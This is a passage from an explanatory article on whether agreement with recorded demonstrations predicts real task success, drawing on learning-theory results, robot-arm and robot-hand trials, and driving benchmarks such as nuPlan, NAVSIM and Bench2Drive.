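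In a cell the learner hasn't seen, answer 1 is wrong if the coin picked 2 and the cell lies in the secret column, which has probability ½ × 1/100 = 0.5%. The same is true of answer 2 and the secret row. The learner can only improve on 0.5% by having seen the cell before. Halving the error therefore requires seeing half of the 10,000 cells, which takes about 6,900 demonstrations when the cells come up at random. If the learner sees full sets instead, one cell where answer 1 is missing reveals the secret column, and such a cell turns up after 200 examples on average. After that, the learner can answer 2 in that column and 1 everywhere else, which is wrong in at most one cell of the grid.

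| Grid | Error in unseen cells | Demonstrations needed to halve it | Full sets needed to find the column, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 0.5% | about 6,900 | 200 |
| 200 × 200 | 0.25% | about 27,700 | 400 |

This is consistent with the log₂ N limit on mistakes. The 100 by 100 grid allows about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns of coin tosses, so log₂ N is about 10,000.

The exponent ℓ describes the worst case. Some problems that are equally complex by the paper's measure need only about 1/ε demonstrations. The constants in the theorem are also small. For the simplest problem it covers with ℓ = 2, the proven minimum is about 27 demonstrations for an error of 0.1% and about 2,700 for 0.01%. (Hanneke and colleagues developed these results on demonstrations with help from Claude and ChatGPT.)

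### Several answers at once

Best-of-k scoring, called pass@k in question answering, gives a system credit if any of its k answers is correct. This makes learning from demonstrations easier. If the demonstrator is always right, the weighting method in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* extends to k answers, and the limit on mistakes for N rules falls from log₂ N to the logarithm of N to base k + 1. With 1,024 rules and three answers per question, the limit is 5 mistakes instead of 10.

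The benefit of giving more than one answer is larger when the demonstrator is fallible. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove that a learner giving one answer can need a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the demonstrator's success rate. With two or more answers, a number proportional to 1/ε is enough, however bad the demonstrator is.

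They explain this with one question that has two possible answers, only one of which is right. Suppose the demonstrator gives the right answer 52% of the time, and the learner must match that accuracy to within one percentage point. Guessing is right only 50% of the time, so a learner that may give only one answer must find out which answer the demonstrator favours. Doing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,700 demonstrations. If the demonstrator is right 50.2% of the time and the learner must come within 0.1 points, it takes about 170,000. A learner that may give two answers can return both and always include the right one, without any demonstrations.

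Raising k further also reduces the part of the requirement that depends on the number of rules, from log N to log N/log k. Going from 2 answers to 16 divides this part by four. Chakraborty and Ma show that this second gain can disappear under a stricter standard, where one policy has to do about as well as the demonstrator under every rule on the list at once. The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε still holds under that standard.

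These results assume that someone or something picks out the best answer afterwards. A test suite can do this for programs, and a proof checker can do it for proofs. In the example with two answers, a user who can't tell which is right has to guess, and does slightly worse than the demonstrator. The comparison also favours the learner, since it sets the best of the learner's k answers against a single answer from the demonstrator. As in the work these results build on, the learner must know a finite list of possible rules.

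### Learning and scoring

All of these learning results count an answer as correct if it is in the acceptable set. An evaluator who has only demonstrations can't check this, and so may be unable to tell from the recordings that a learner has succeeded. In the three-answer problem, a policy that always answers 1 never matches a demonstrator who avoids that answer. The policy is either always right or always wrong, and its score is the same in both cases, as with the puddle and the obstacle.

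Hanneke and colleagues give a second example, with a single question whose correct answers vary with circumstances that the learner can't see. The demonstrations show answers A, B and C a third of the time each, which could arise in at least three ways. In the first case, A and B are both correct two thirds of the time, the demonstrator tosses a coin to choose between them, and only C is correct the rest of the time. In the second, B and C are the pair and A is the exception. In the third, A and C are the pair and B is the exception. A policy that always answers C matches the demonstrator 33% of the time in every case, but it is correct 33% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. The researchers prove that every learner's error must be at least 11 percentage points above the best possible in at least one of the three cases.

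Learning can also work where scoring by agreement fails. The weighting method is right every time on the question with 101 correct answers because it starts from a list of possible rules. The evaluator could use such a list too, but would then be scoring against sets of acceptable answers instead of by agreement with the demonstrator.

Among these results, Yang and colleagues' bound is the most useful for interpreting a score, because it shows which quantities are missing. For a one-step task with a single correct action, such as clicking a button named in the instruction, U is zero and the match rate is the success rate on the recorded screens. For longer tasks, an evaluator can estimate U by checking some of the outputs that didn't match. In the ten-step example with a 60% match rate, the guarantee is 80% if 95% of the non-matching actions are valid, and zero if 75% are. An evaluator could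 easily tell these two cases apart by checking 100 non-matching actions picked at random. C would still be unknown, because it depends on which screens the agent reaches when it acts.

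## Robot trials that compare demonstration error with task success

To compare agreement with success, researchers train a set of policies, measure each one's error on demonstrations kept out of training, and count its successes over many runs on a robot. They then correlate error with success across the policies. Many use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the policies. A value of −1 means that policies with lower error always succeed more often, 0 means there is no relation between the rankings, and +1 means that policies with higher error always succeed more often.

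A weak correlation between demonstration error and task success can have two causes. Offline error makes a policy look worse than it is on the robot when the policy uses a valid alternative to the demonstrator's motion, and better than it is when the robot encounters situations the demonstrations didn't record. The correlation alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

### How errors compound

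When a robot makes a slightly wrong movement, its next camera image differs slightly from those in training, which makes its next movement more likely to be wrong too. This is called compounding error, and it doesn't occur in offline tests. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), a DeepMind study of agents in a virtual playroom, gives the standard result for a policy that errs at a rate ε on the demonstrator's frames, in a task of T steps. The total error grows in proportion to εT if each mistake affects only the step where it happens, but it can grow in proportion to εT² if mistakes also spoil later steps.

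Suppose a policy is wrong on 0.1% of recorded frames. In a 100-step task, it makes 0.1 wrong moves on average if its mistakes stay isolated, but about 4.9 if every move after the first mistake is also wrong. In a 200-step task, the averages are 0.2 and about 19. The offline error rate is 0.1% in all four cases. The higher averages are the worst case, and a policy that can recover from a mistake makes far fewer wrong moves.

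### Four kinds of policy on one arm

Cowling's experiment with the cheap robot arm and the green ball covers four policy families. ACT predicts a block of future actions directly, and Diffusion Policy produces one by removing noise. Both learned the task only from Cowling's demonstrations. SmolVLA and π0.5 had already been trained on data from other robots and take a written instruction. Cowling trained each family on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, repeating the training with different random seeds.

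The comparison uses 82 trained models. Their 930 trials on the arm come from a companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), which tested every model on the same ten arrangements of the balls and allowed 30 seconds to get the green one into the basket.

Within every family, models with lower error tended to succeed more often. But models trained on more demonstrations had both lower error and higher success. To check how much of the correlation the amount of data could explain, Cowling simulated the trials 5,000 times, giving the same chance of success to all models from the same family that were trained on the same number of demonstrations. Diffusion Policy appears twice in the table because Cowling also trained it on copies of the demonstrations without the still period at the start.

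| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among models trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, still period removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

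The measured correlations between demonstration error and task success are about as strong as differences in the number of demonstrations would produce on their own. Ranking the models by how much data each one had would have predicted their task success about as well as ranking them by error.

None of the correlations in the last column is distinguishable from zero, but the test is weak. Most models had only ten trials, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way in each success rate. When Cowling tested the same model twice, the two results differed by two successes in ten on average. If models trained on the same data are about equally good, any offline score has little variation in success to predict.

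Between families, higher demonstration error generally went with higher task success. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between the two across the five rows of the table was +0.90. Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials.

Part of this reversal comes from how Cowling defined the error. It covers the actions a policy would carry out before predicting again, or 24 time steps for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 100 for ACT. Predictions further ahead are less accurate, so this measure puts ACT at a disadvantage. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 are directly comparable. With 200 demonstrations their errors were almost the same (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%.

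### Arms that never start

Most of that difference came from trials in which the arm never left its rest pose. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's trials and never with π0.5 or ACT. With Diffusion Policy trained on the original recordings, it happened in 96%.

According to Cowling, the recordings begin with the operator sitting still for a median of 2.8 seconds, and these frames make up 17.4% of the data. The correct prediction for them is to stay still. Offline, the recording continues whatever the policy predicts, and the policy can then predict the rest of the task well. On the robot, a policy that stays still gets almost the same image again, so it may stay still until the 30 seconds run out.

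This differs from ordinary compounding error because the arm doesn't drift away from what the demonstrator did. Even an acceptability score would miss the problem if it judged one frame at a time, since waiting a moment longer is acceptable in any single frame. Yang and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee for phone agents by assuming that a task fails only if the agent took an invalid action.

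To test the explanation, Cowling compared four Diffusion Policy models with versions trained on the shortened recordings, using the same number of demonstrations and the same random seed. Success rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. The error on held-out demonstrations got slightly worse, although the two sets of frames aren't strictly comparable. Because only the still period changed, this comparison is the study's clearest evidence for any single cause of failure. Cowling also cites an earlier report that OpenVLA, another robot policy, had the same problem and froze during tests until its developers removed near-zero actions from its training data.

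Lighting contributed too, because the room was dimmer during the trials than during the recordings. In a separate test under brighter light, Diffusion Policy models trained on the original recordings started in 16 of 50 trials, compared with 2 of 50 for the same models in dim light. Measuring error on held-out demonstrations couldn't detect this problem either, because they were recorded in the original lighting.

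The offline error was a more useful guide to success in trials where the arm started moving. For SmolVLA, its correlation with success in these trials was −0.81, while its correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 succeeded in 71% and 73% of started trials, in line with their similar errors. However, the −0.81 correlation was calculated across models trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, so the amount of data may explain much of it.

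The experiment provides little evidence about valid alternatives, because nobody marked which other motions would have worked. Cowling notes that Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 pick one of several plausible motions, so their error can be high when that motion differs from the demonstrator's, while ACT predicts something near the middle. Cowling suggests that this may partly explain why ACT had the highest error but performed well on the robot. But this difference should lower ACT's error, since a middle prediction tends to reduce the expected error, as in the obstacle example. ACT's 100-step horizon is a more likely explanation.

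All these results come from one task, one arm and one operator, so the ranking of the four families may well be different elsewhere.

### Sixty-seven offline measures

Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, tested a much larger set of policies and offline measures. A five-fingered robot hand had to unplug a network cable from one socket and plug it into another. The researchers evaluated 281 policies from seven families in about 1,700 trials. They also ran policies on held-out recordings and computed 67 measures, including validation loss, many kinds of distance from the demonstrated actions, and the smoothness of the predicted path.

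With so many measures, some will correlate with success by chance. The researchers therefore called a correlation reliable only if it remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, kept its sign when they left out any one policy, and covered at least ten trained models.

Five measures passed, and only for 21 models of one family, iDP3, which works from three-dimensional points captured by a depth camera. These were the predicted path's mean speed, length, length ratio, spectral power and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Their correlations with successful insertion ranged from −0.70 to −0.80, so models with shorter and smoother paths tended to do better. The measures also correlated with each other at 0.82 to 0.99, and Abbas and colleagues treat them as a single smoothness score.

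None of the five compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's. Smoothness probably helped because a policy with jittery predictions hovered at the socket and misaligned the connector. Many different good motions are smooth, so a policy can score well without copying the recorded path.

No measure passed for picking up the connector, or for groups that mixed policies using ordinary images with policies using three-dimensional points. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at first contact, which recorded observations don't reproduce. Unrecorded situations would then explain the result, but the study's correlations can't distinguish this explanation from policies choosing valid alternatives to the demonstrator's actions.

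A small check in the same study is more informative on this point. To choose a control rate, the researchers replayed recorded commands on the robot, and fewer than half of the replays succeeded. A replay has no action error relative to its own demonstration, so valid alternatives to the demonstrated actions can't explain the failures. Small differences in position or contact may have caused them, because a replay can't correct for such differences as a policy with a camera can.

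### Choosing a model by its validation loss

Researchers had already seen a large mismatch between demonstration error and task success in simulation. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, the study behind the robomimic benchmark, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved many versions of each policy during training and ran each version 50 times. They then compared the version that had the lowest validation loss to the one that did best.

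| Simulated task | Success of the best version | Success of the version with the lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a square nut on a rod | 80.7% | 2.7% |
| Passing a hammer between two arms | 64.0% | 0.7% |

These figures come from a test with 30% of the demonstrations held out, three times the usual share, so a shortage of validation data is an unlikely explanation. Across the simulated tasks, choosing by validation loss or simply taking the last version cost between 10% and 100% of the best version's success rate. (Cowling cites this as a drop of 50% to 100% "on the robot", which is not what the study reports.)

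The loss on new demonstrations was lowest after 100 to 300 training passes, while success peaked much later. One possible reason is that the loss depends on the policy's full probability distribution, which has several peaks, each with some spread. In the trials, Mandlekar and colleagues reduced that spread almost to zero, so the robot acted on the peaks alone. An overconfident policy can therefore have a worse loss even while its peaks move closer to the demonstrator's actions.

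Cowling found a similar divergence in Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, whose training loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted demonstration. During training, this loss rose two- to five-fold on held-out demonstrations, while the error in the actions the policies output fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run after a tenth of its training. For the 21 iDP3 models, Abbas and colleagues found a correlation of only +0.08 between the best validation loss and successful insertion.

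Some of the weak results for validation loss may therefore have causes other than compounding errors or valid alternative actions. Mandlekar and colleagues' comparison also can't separate the effects of those two. The demonstrations in the table came from a single experienced operator, which reduces differences in style, but one person can still do the same task in several ways.

### Agents that predict people worse and do tasks better

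The DeepMind study changed the training method instead. In its virtual playroom, one person gave an instruction, such as to lift an object, and another carried it out. The researchers recorded 610,608 of these episodes, kept a tenth for validation and trained agents to imitate the players. Human raters then watched and judged whether the agents followed the instructions.

| Training | Judged successful |
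|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 20% |
| Copying, plus extra training on images and language | 37% |
| The same, plus practice in the playroom | 47% |
| The same, with recorded human instructions in half of the practice | 57% |

The two agents that had practised in the playroom assigned a lower probability to the recorded human actions than the two that hadn't, but did the tasks better. The most useful comparison is between the agents that scored 37% and 47%, because they differ only in practice. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* presents practice as a remedy for compounding error, since the agent learns from situations that its own mistakes create.

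Valid alternatives may also have contributed. During practice, the agent earned a reward when a classifier classed its behaviour as human. The classifier received what the agent saw and heard but not its actions, so the agent could earn the reward by reaching a human-looking situation through different actions. The recordings also contain alternatives. In one, a player asked for "the object next to the magenta table", presumably meaning a toy aeroplane, and the other player lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table. The researchers counted this as a success, but an agent that lifted the aeroplane would have matched the recording poorly.

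### Separating the two causes

The best evidence that valid alternative motions weaken the link between demonstration error and task success comes from measuring error only where the choice of motion matters most. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe that a robot carrying a bottle can lift it higher or lower on the way, but has to grasp it precisely. They had a vision-language model mark the critical stretches of each demonstration, such as grasps and insertions. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between squared error and success was −0.61 over all frames and −0.78 over the critical ones. It strengthened to −0.87 when they also corrected for small timing differences and copied the smoothing used on the robot.

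The improvement would make sense if much of the error in the other frames came from harmless differences. But it could also arise because mistakes near a grasp have worse consequences, or because the excluded frames include periods when the robot barely moves.

Huang and colleagues also tested policies on four real tasks. For two of them, the same operators recorded the training and validation demonstrations. The ordinary error's correlation with performance averaged −0.70 over the four tests on these tasks. For the other two tasks, different operators recorded the validation demonstrations, and the average was +0.05. A policy that had learned one operator's style could have a high error against another operator's demonstrations without being worse at the task. But each correlation covers only four policies, and the two pairs of tasks differed in more than their operators.

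Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, come closer to isolating the effect of acting. In their simulated homes, a robot learns someone's routine and moves objects before the person needs them. Both the offline and closed-loop scores compare the robot's moves with what the person would have done alone, so either score can count a useful alternative as wrong. Two existing methods scored 0.634 and 0.677 offline, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a closed-loop test, where the robot's moves changed the home and a scripted person carried on with the routine, the scores fell to 0.264 and 0.296.

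The likely reason is that a misplaced object changes the situation from which the robot makes its next prediction. The methods also retrained every five days on data that included their own mistakes, which may have made the problem worse. When a language model played the person and could accept, undo or redirect the robot's moves, the scores were 0.216 and 0.002, and in the last case the robot created far more work than it saved.

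Running robot policies in a simulator addresses both causes, because errors can build up and any route to the goal counts. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) found that simulated success tracked real success much better than validation error did. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the average correlations for six versions of Google robot policies as 0.924 for simulated success and 0.308 for validation error, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. This comparison can't show how much each cause contributed. Simulated results can also be wrong for a particular policy. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a policy that did very badly at putting a toy eggplant in a simulated sink but often succeeded with the real robot.

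Offline error sometimes tracks success well. *WorldToken* (2026) tested 50 policies in simulated kitchens and found that lower error generally went with higher success. In all ten matched comparisons, policies trained on 2,900 demonstrations per task had lower error and higher success than those trained on 1,000. As in Cowling's experiment, the additional data may explain both improvements. The policies were also similar to one another, and software had generated the demonstrations from only 50 human examples per task, so differences in style probably contributed less to the error.

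## Driving tests that compare human trajectories with safe driving

A driving planner usually outputs waypoints, the positions where the car should be at regular intervals over the next few seconds. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions, (1/T) Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖, where p̂ₜ is the planned position at step t, pₜ is the recorded position and T is the number of steps. The final displacement error is the distance at the last step. Papers often label the average "L2".

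The recorded human path became the reference largely because researchers already had it. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) describe imitating human drivers as the dominant way to train a single network to drive, and note that large amounts of human driving data are easy to collect. The same recordings can then serve as a test. Older systems had separate parts, such as object detection, that engineers could check one at a time. A network that turns camera images directly into steering has no such parts, so researchers measured its prediction error on expert driving, according to *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018).

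*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives a simple example in which distance from the recorded human path fails to distinguish safe driving from unsafe driving. On a motorway, merging left and merging right can be equally far from the recorded path, even if one lane is free and the other has a car in it.

### Steering error and completed trips

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, and tested each at several points in training on 25 trips. The demonstrator was a program that knew the map and the position of every vehicle. The researchers then correlated each network's error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed, using only the half of the models with the lowest error. (This probably weakened the correlations, because the remaining models were more alike.)

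| Offline measure | Strength of correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, forward camera, with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error, forward and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of errors above 10% of the correct steering angle, forward camera | 0.64 |
| Wrong choice among left, straight and right, forward camera | 0.65 |

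The second and third rows also use squared error, but with different recordings. The side cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what the car would see if it had veered off course. Adding these views nearly doubled the correlation, which suggests that much of the mismatch came from situations the demonstrator never encountered. Other valid ways to drive probably mattered less here than with human drivers, because one program did all the driving and the networks received its turning instructions.

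Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a large steering error in a turn, but the error was so brief that it barely affected the average.

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a newer system on 36 longer routes, averaging 1.5 km. They used CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The measure based on the choice among left, straight and right, which had been best with a forward camera in 2018, had a correlation of only 0.22 with this score. The 10% threshold measure reached 0.56, and final displacement error did better than either. The researchers got 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in situations where randomly switching off parts of the network changed its output a lot. An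 offline measure that works in one simulated town may therefore predict driving performance poorly on harder routes.

### Rankings that reverse

The nuPlan benchmark made the mismatch hard to ignore, because it scores the same planners both ways. It builds 15-second simulations from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score falls as a plan moves away from the human path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress, speed and comfort. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, report these results, all out of 100:

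| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

IDM is a set of rules, more than twenty years old, for following the car ahead at a safe distance. PDM-Open is a small network trained to predict the human path. One scenario shows both causes of mismatch. IDM stayed safely on the road but got a low open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but its small errors built up until the car left the road.

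PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid follows the same plan for two seconds and then uses a network to move the later waypoints closer to where a human would go. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of any plan, so the two planners drive identically. The network's corrections still doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the official description of nuPlan, notes that the closed-loop results may be biased towards IDM as a planner because the reactive traffic follows rules similar to IDM's. This bias can't explain the whole reversal, since IDM also beats PDM-Open by 26 points when the other cars follow their recorded paths.

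Tests on nuScenes, a dataset made for tasks such as object detection, have a different problem. About 75% of its scenes involve simple straight driving, according to *NAVSIM* (2024). AD-MLP, a small network that received data on the car's own motion but no camera images, matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that systems with cameras also relied mostly on the car's own motion when they received that data.

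The problem is partly due to the dataset. Bench2Drive, a newer benchmark, consists of 220 short CARLA routes, each with a hazardous situation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) compiled results for this benchmark in *iPad*. AD-MLP has an average displacement error of 3.64 metres and completes no routes successfully, while no other system has an error above 1.96 metres. Displacement error can identify a planner that drives without seeing the road if the recordings contain enough driving that isn't straight ahead.

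### Closer plans that crash

In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) tested recent planners in HUGSIM, which reconstructs realistic camera views from recorded drives. They measured how far one planner's plans (VaVAM's) lay from the human path during each simulated drive. The median distance was 1.2 metres in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in drives that reached the end.

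This doesn't mean that staying close to the human path causes collisions, because the two groups contain different scenes and a car that crashes early has had less time to move away from the path. HUGSIM also adds vehicles that weren't there when the human drove. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of HUGSIM scenarios contain these vehicles, and that in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers towards the car. A replay of the human drive scores 0.88 out of 1 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them. In many of these scenes, the recorded path is no longer safe, so a plan close to it may lead into an added vehicle.

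The second experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more informative because they used the same planners and changed one thing. They kept the last waypoint of each plan fixed and smoothed the earlier ones, taking the car's recent motion into account.

| Planner | Change in average displacement error | Waypoints beyond motion limits | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | −0.03 m | 44% → 0% | 23.1 → 39.6 |
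| UniAD | +0.03 m | 16% → 0% | 27.8 → 37.3 |

The scores rose by 16.5 and 9.5 points out of 100, although the plans moved only centimetres relative to the human path. UniAD's plans moved slightly away from it. The motion limits cover acceleration, turning and jerk.

Displacement error misses such faults because it treats each waypoint separately. Suppose a plan has one waypoint every half second. If every waypoint is 20 cm to the left of the human path, the average error is 20 cm and the car drives slightly to the left. If the waypoints alternate between 20 cm left and 20 cm right, the average error is the same, but following them would require a sideways acceleration of about 3.2 m/s² that reverses every half second, which a controller can't track smoothly. This would be a fault even if the human path were the only valid one, and it is present in the plan before the car has gone anywhere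 unfamiliar.

### A correlation that is easy to misread

Guo and colleagues took 20 saved versions of their own planner, iPad, and correlated several offline measures with success on Bench2Drive. L2 displacement error correlated negatively with success, so versions whose plans were closer to the demonstrator's tended to drive better. The paper reports this alongside negative correlations for collision avoidance, safety margin and comfort. Higher scores are better on those three measures, so versions that scored better on them tended to drive worse.

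Guo and colleagues suggest that the collision scores were misleading because they were calculated as if other vehicles wouldn't react, and that the comfort score was misleading because Bench2Drive often requires hard braking. The 20 versions tested may also have differed little, since they all came from the later part of one planner's training.

The relationship between displacement error and driving score is weaker across different planners. The paper lists both an L2 error and a driving score for 11 systems, and the rank correlation between the two is about −0.26, or almost zero without AD-MLP. One system with an error of 1.70 metres has a driving score of 59.9, while UniAD has less than half that error and scores 45.8. Displacement error may help to choose among versions of one planner but be of little use for comparing different designs.

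### How NAVSIM scores a plan

The NAVSIM benchmark replaces distance from the human path with a short simulation. The planner receives camera images and other sensor data from one moment in a recorded drive and commits to a four-second plan. A standard controller then steers a simple model of the car along it, while all other road users follow their recorded paths. *FlowR2A* (2026) gives the output as 41 states of the car at intervals of 0.1 seconds. The scorer uses them to compute five values:

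- **Collision:** 0 if the car hits another road user and is at fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1. Being hit while stationary doesn't count.
- **Road area:** 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.
- **Time to collision:** 0 if at any step the car would hit something within one second by continuing at the same speed and in the same direction, and otherwise 1.
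- **Comfort:** 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning exceeds a fixed limit, and otherwise 1.
- **Progress:** the distance travelled along the route, divided by the distance that PDM-Closed could safely have covered, up to a maximum of 1.

The total is

collision × road area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

A plan that breaks no rule and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If it comes within a second of a collision, it scores 0.50, and if one wheel leaves the road, it scores zero. The score doesn't depend on the human path, so a plan loses no points for passing an obstacle on the other side if that side is equally safe and quick. Human drivers average 94.8 out of 100, losing points mainly because they make less progress than PDM-Closed could.

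The human path does affect which scenes are in the test. *NAVSIM* removes scenes where the human scores below 0.8, to ensure that an acceptable solution exists and to exclude labelling errors. It also removes scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction. That policy scores 79 on the unfiltered data and 22 after filtering. Removing scenes with low human scores excludes many bad demonstrations, but it also means that the benchmark can't measure how a planner performs where the human drove badly.

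### NAVSIM scores and closed-loop driving

The NAVSIM researchers checked the new score by running 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners on 396 scenarios in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. For every type of planner, the new score correlated better with closed-loop results than the displacement-based score did. However, the test favours the new score because it uses nearly the same components as nuPlan's closed-loop score. If those components omit something important, such as obeying traffic lights, neither score measures it. Aich and colleagues found a weaker correlation in CARLA, where traffic reacts and the physics are more complex.

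Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results for eight systems to compare NAVSIM scores with Bench2Drive driving scores in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, and found a rank correlation of 0.90.

| System | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
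| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The two benchmarks order only three of the 28 pairs of systems differently. But with just eight systems, a rough 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.5 to 0.98. All three disagreements are among the five highest-scoring systems, which a developer would most want to tell apart, and the rank correlation among those five is only 0.6. The eight systems also differ in their image networks, sensors and training data, and Wang and colleagues note that one system's scores can differ by about five points across repeated Bench2Drive runs.

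SafeDrive is the clearest exception, with the best collision, road-area and time-to-collision values of the eight but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation doesn't fit their own data well. They say the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately from the driving score. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 also have higher driving scores than SafeDrive, although both make less progress on NAVSIM.

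For comparison, they also report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, but the numbers in their table give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that displacement error ranks these systems poorly.

### High scores and failed turns

Leading planners now score about as well as humans on NAVSIM. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), a version of the planner DrivoR trained on additional data scores 94.6. Gao and colleagues tested whether such planners could make an ordinary turn when they had to drive the car themselves. They collected 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct recorded drives, and counted a turn as failed if, for example, the car left the road, stalled or caused a collision.

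| Planner | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |

The last three columns show the share of turns passed. The same four planners succeeded in 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's own turning scenes, even under a stricter rule. The planner with the lowest NAVSIM score passed the most turns in two of the three simulators. A replay of the human drive passed 88% to 100% of turns.

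NAVSIM doesn't penalise valid alternatives, so they can't explain this gap. Its first version tests planners only from positions the human driver reached. The second adds shifted or rotated starting positions, but these still lie near the human's path and don't result from the planner's own mistakes. Garage's path strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human's on 2% to 3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions inside a junction, and on 12% when it drove itself.

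Gao and colleagues then rotated the simulated car by four degrees as it entered a junction. When the rotation was towards the planner's weaker side, planners failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. They also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees. With this correction, the planners passed 36 of the 71, compared with three when the plans were rotated by the same amount in a random direction. This is direct evidence that small, uncorrected errors caused many of the failures. A test that returns the car to a human-like position before each plan can't detect that weakness.

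### Rated paths and excused violations

Waymo's rater feedback score still uses human judgement as the standard, but instead of relying on one recorded path, it uses the 0-to-10 ratings that Xu and colleagues collected for three paths per scene. The raters picked the three paths from a set of candidates and judged each on five criteria. The second and third paths received a wide range of scores, and many of the third ones fell below 6, so the ratings cover bad driving as well as several acceptable options. A rater who looks at the path through the middle can tell an obstacle from a harmless puddle, which is impossible from recorded choices alone.

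A plan's score depends on how it compares with the rated paths. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes the overall score as the average over eleven categories of situation. Two of the ten best published systems listed in that paper score 7.84 and 7.856. The three rated paths can't cover every good option, so an unusual but safe plan may still lose points. The score is computed offline, so it can't measure recovery from errors. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, treats the score as a complement to average displacement error, and the benchmark reports both.

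The second version of NAVSIM adds rules on traffic lights, driving direction and keeping to the lane. According to Wang and colleagues, it doesn't penalise a planner for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. This exception makes sense when a driver has to cross a lane marking to get around a parked lorry, or when the map is wrong. But it also applies when the human made a mistake, so a planner that makes the same mistake isn't penalised.

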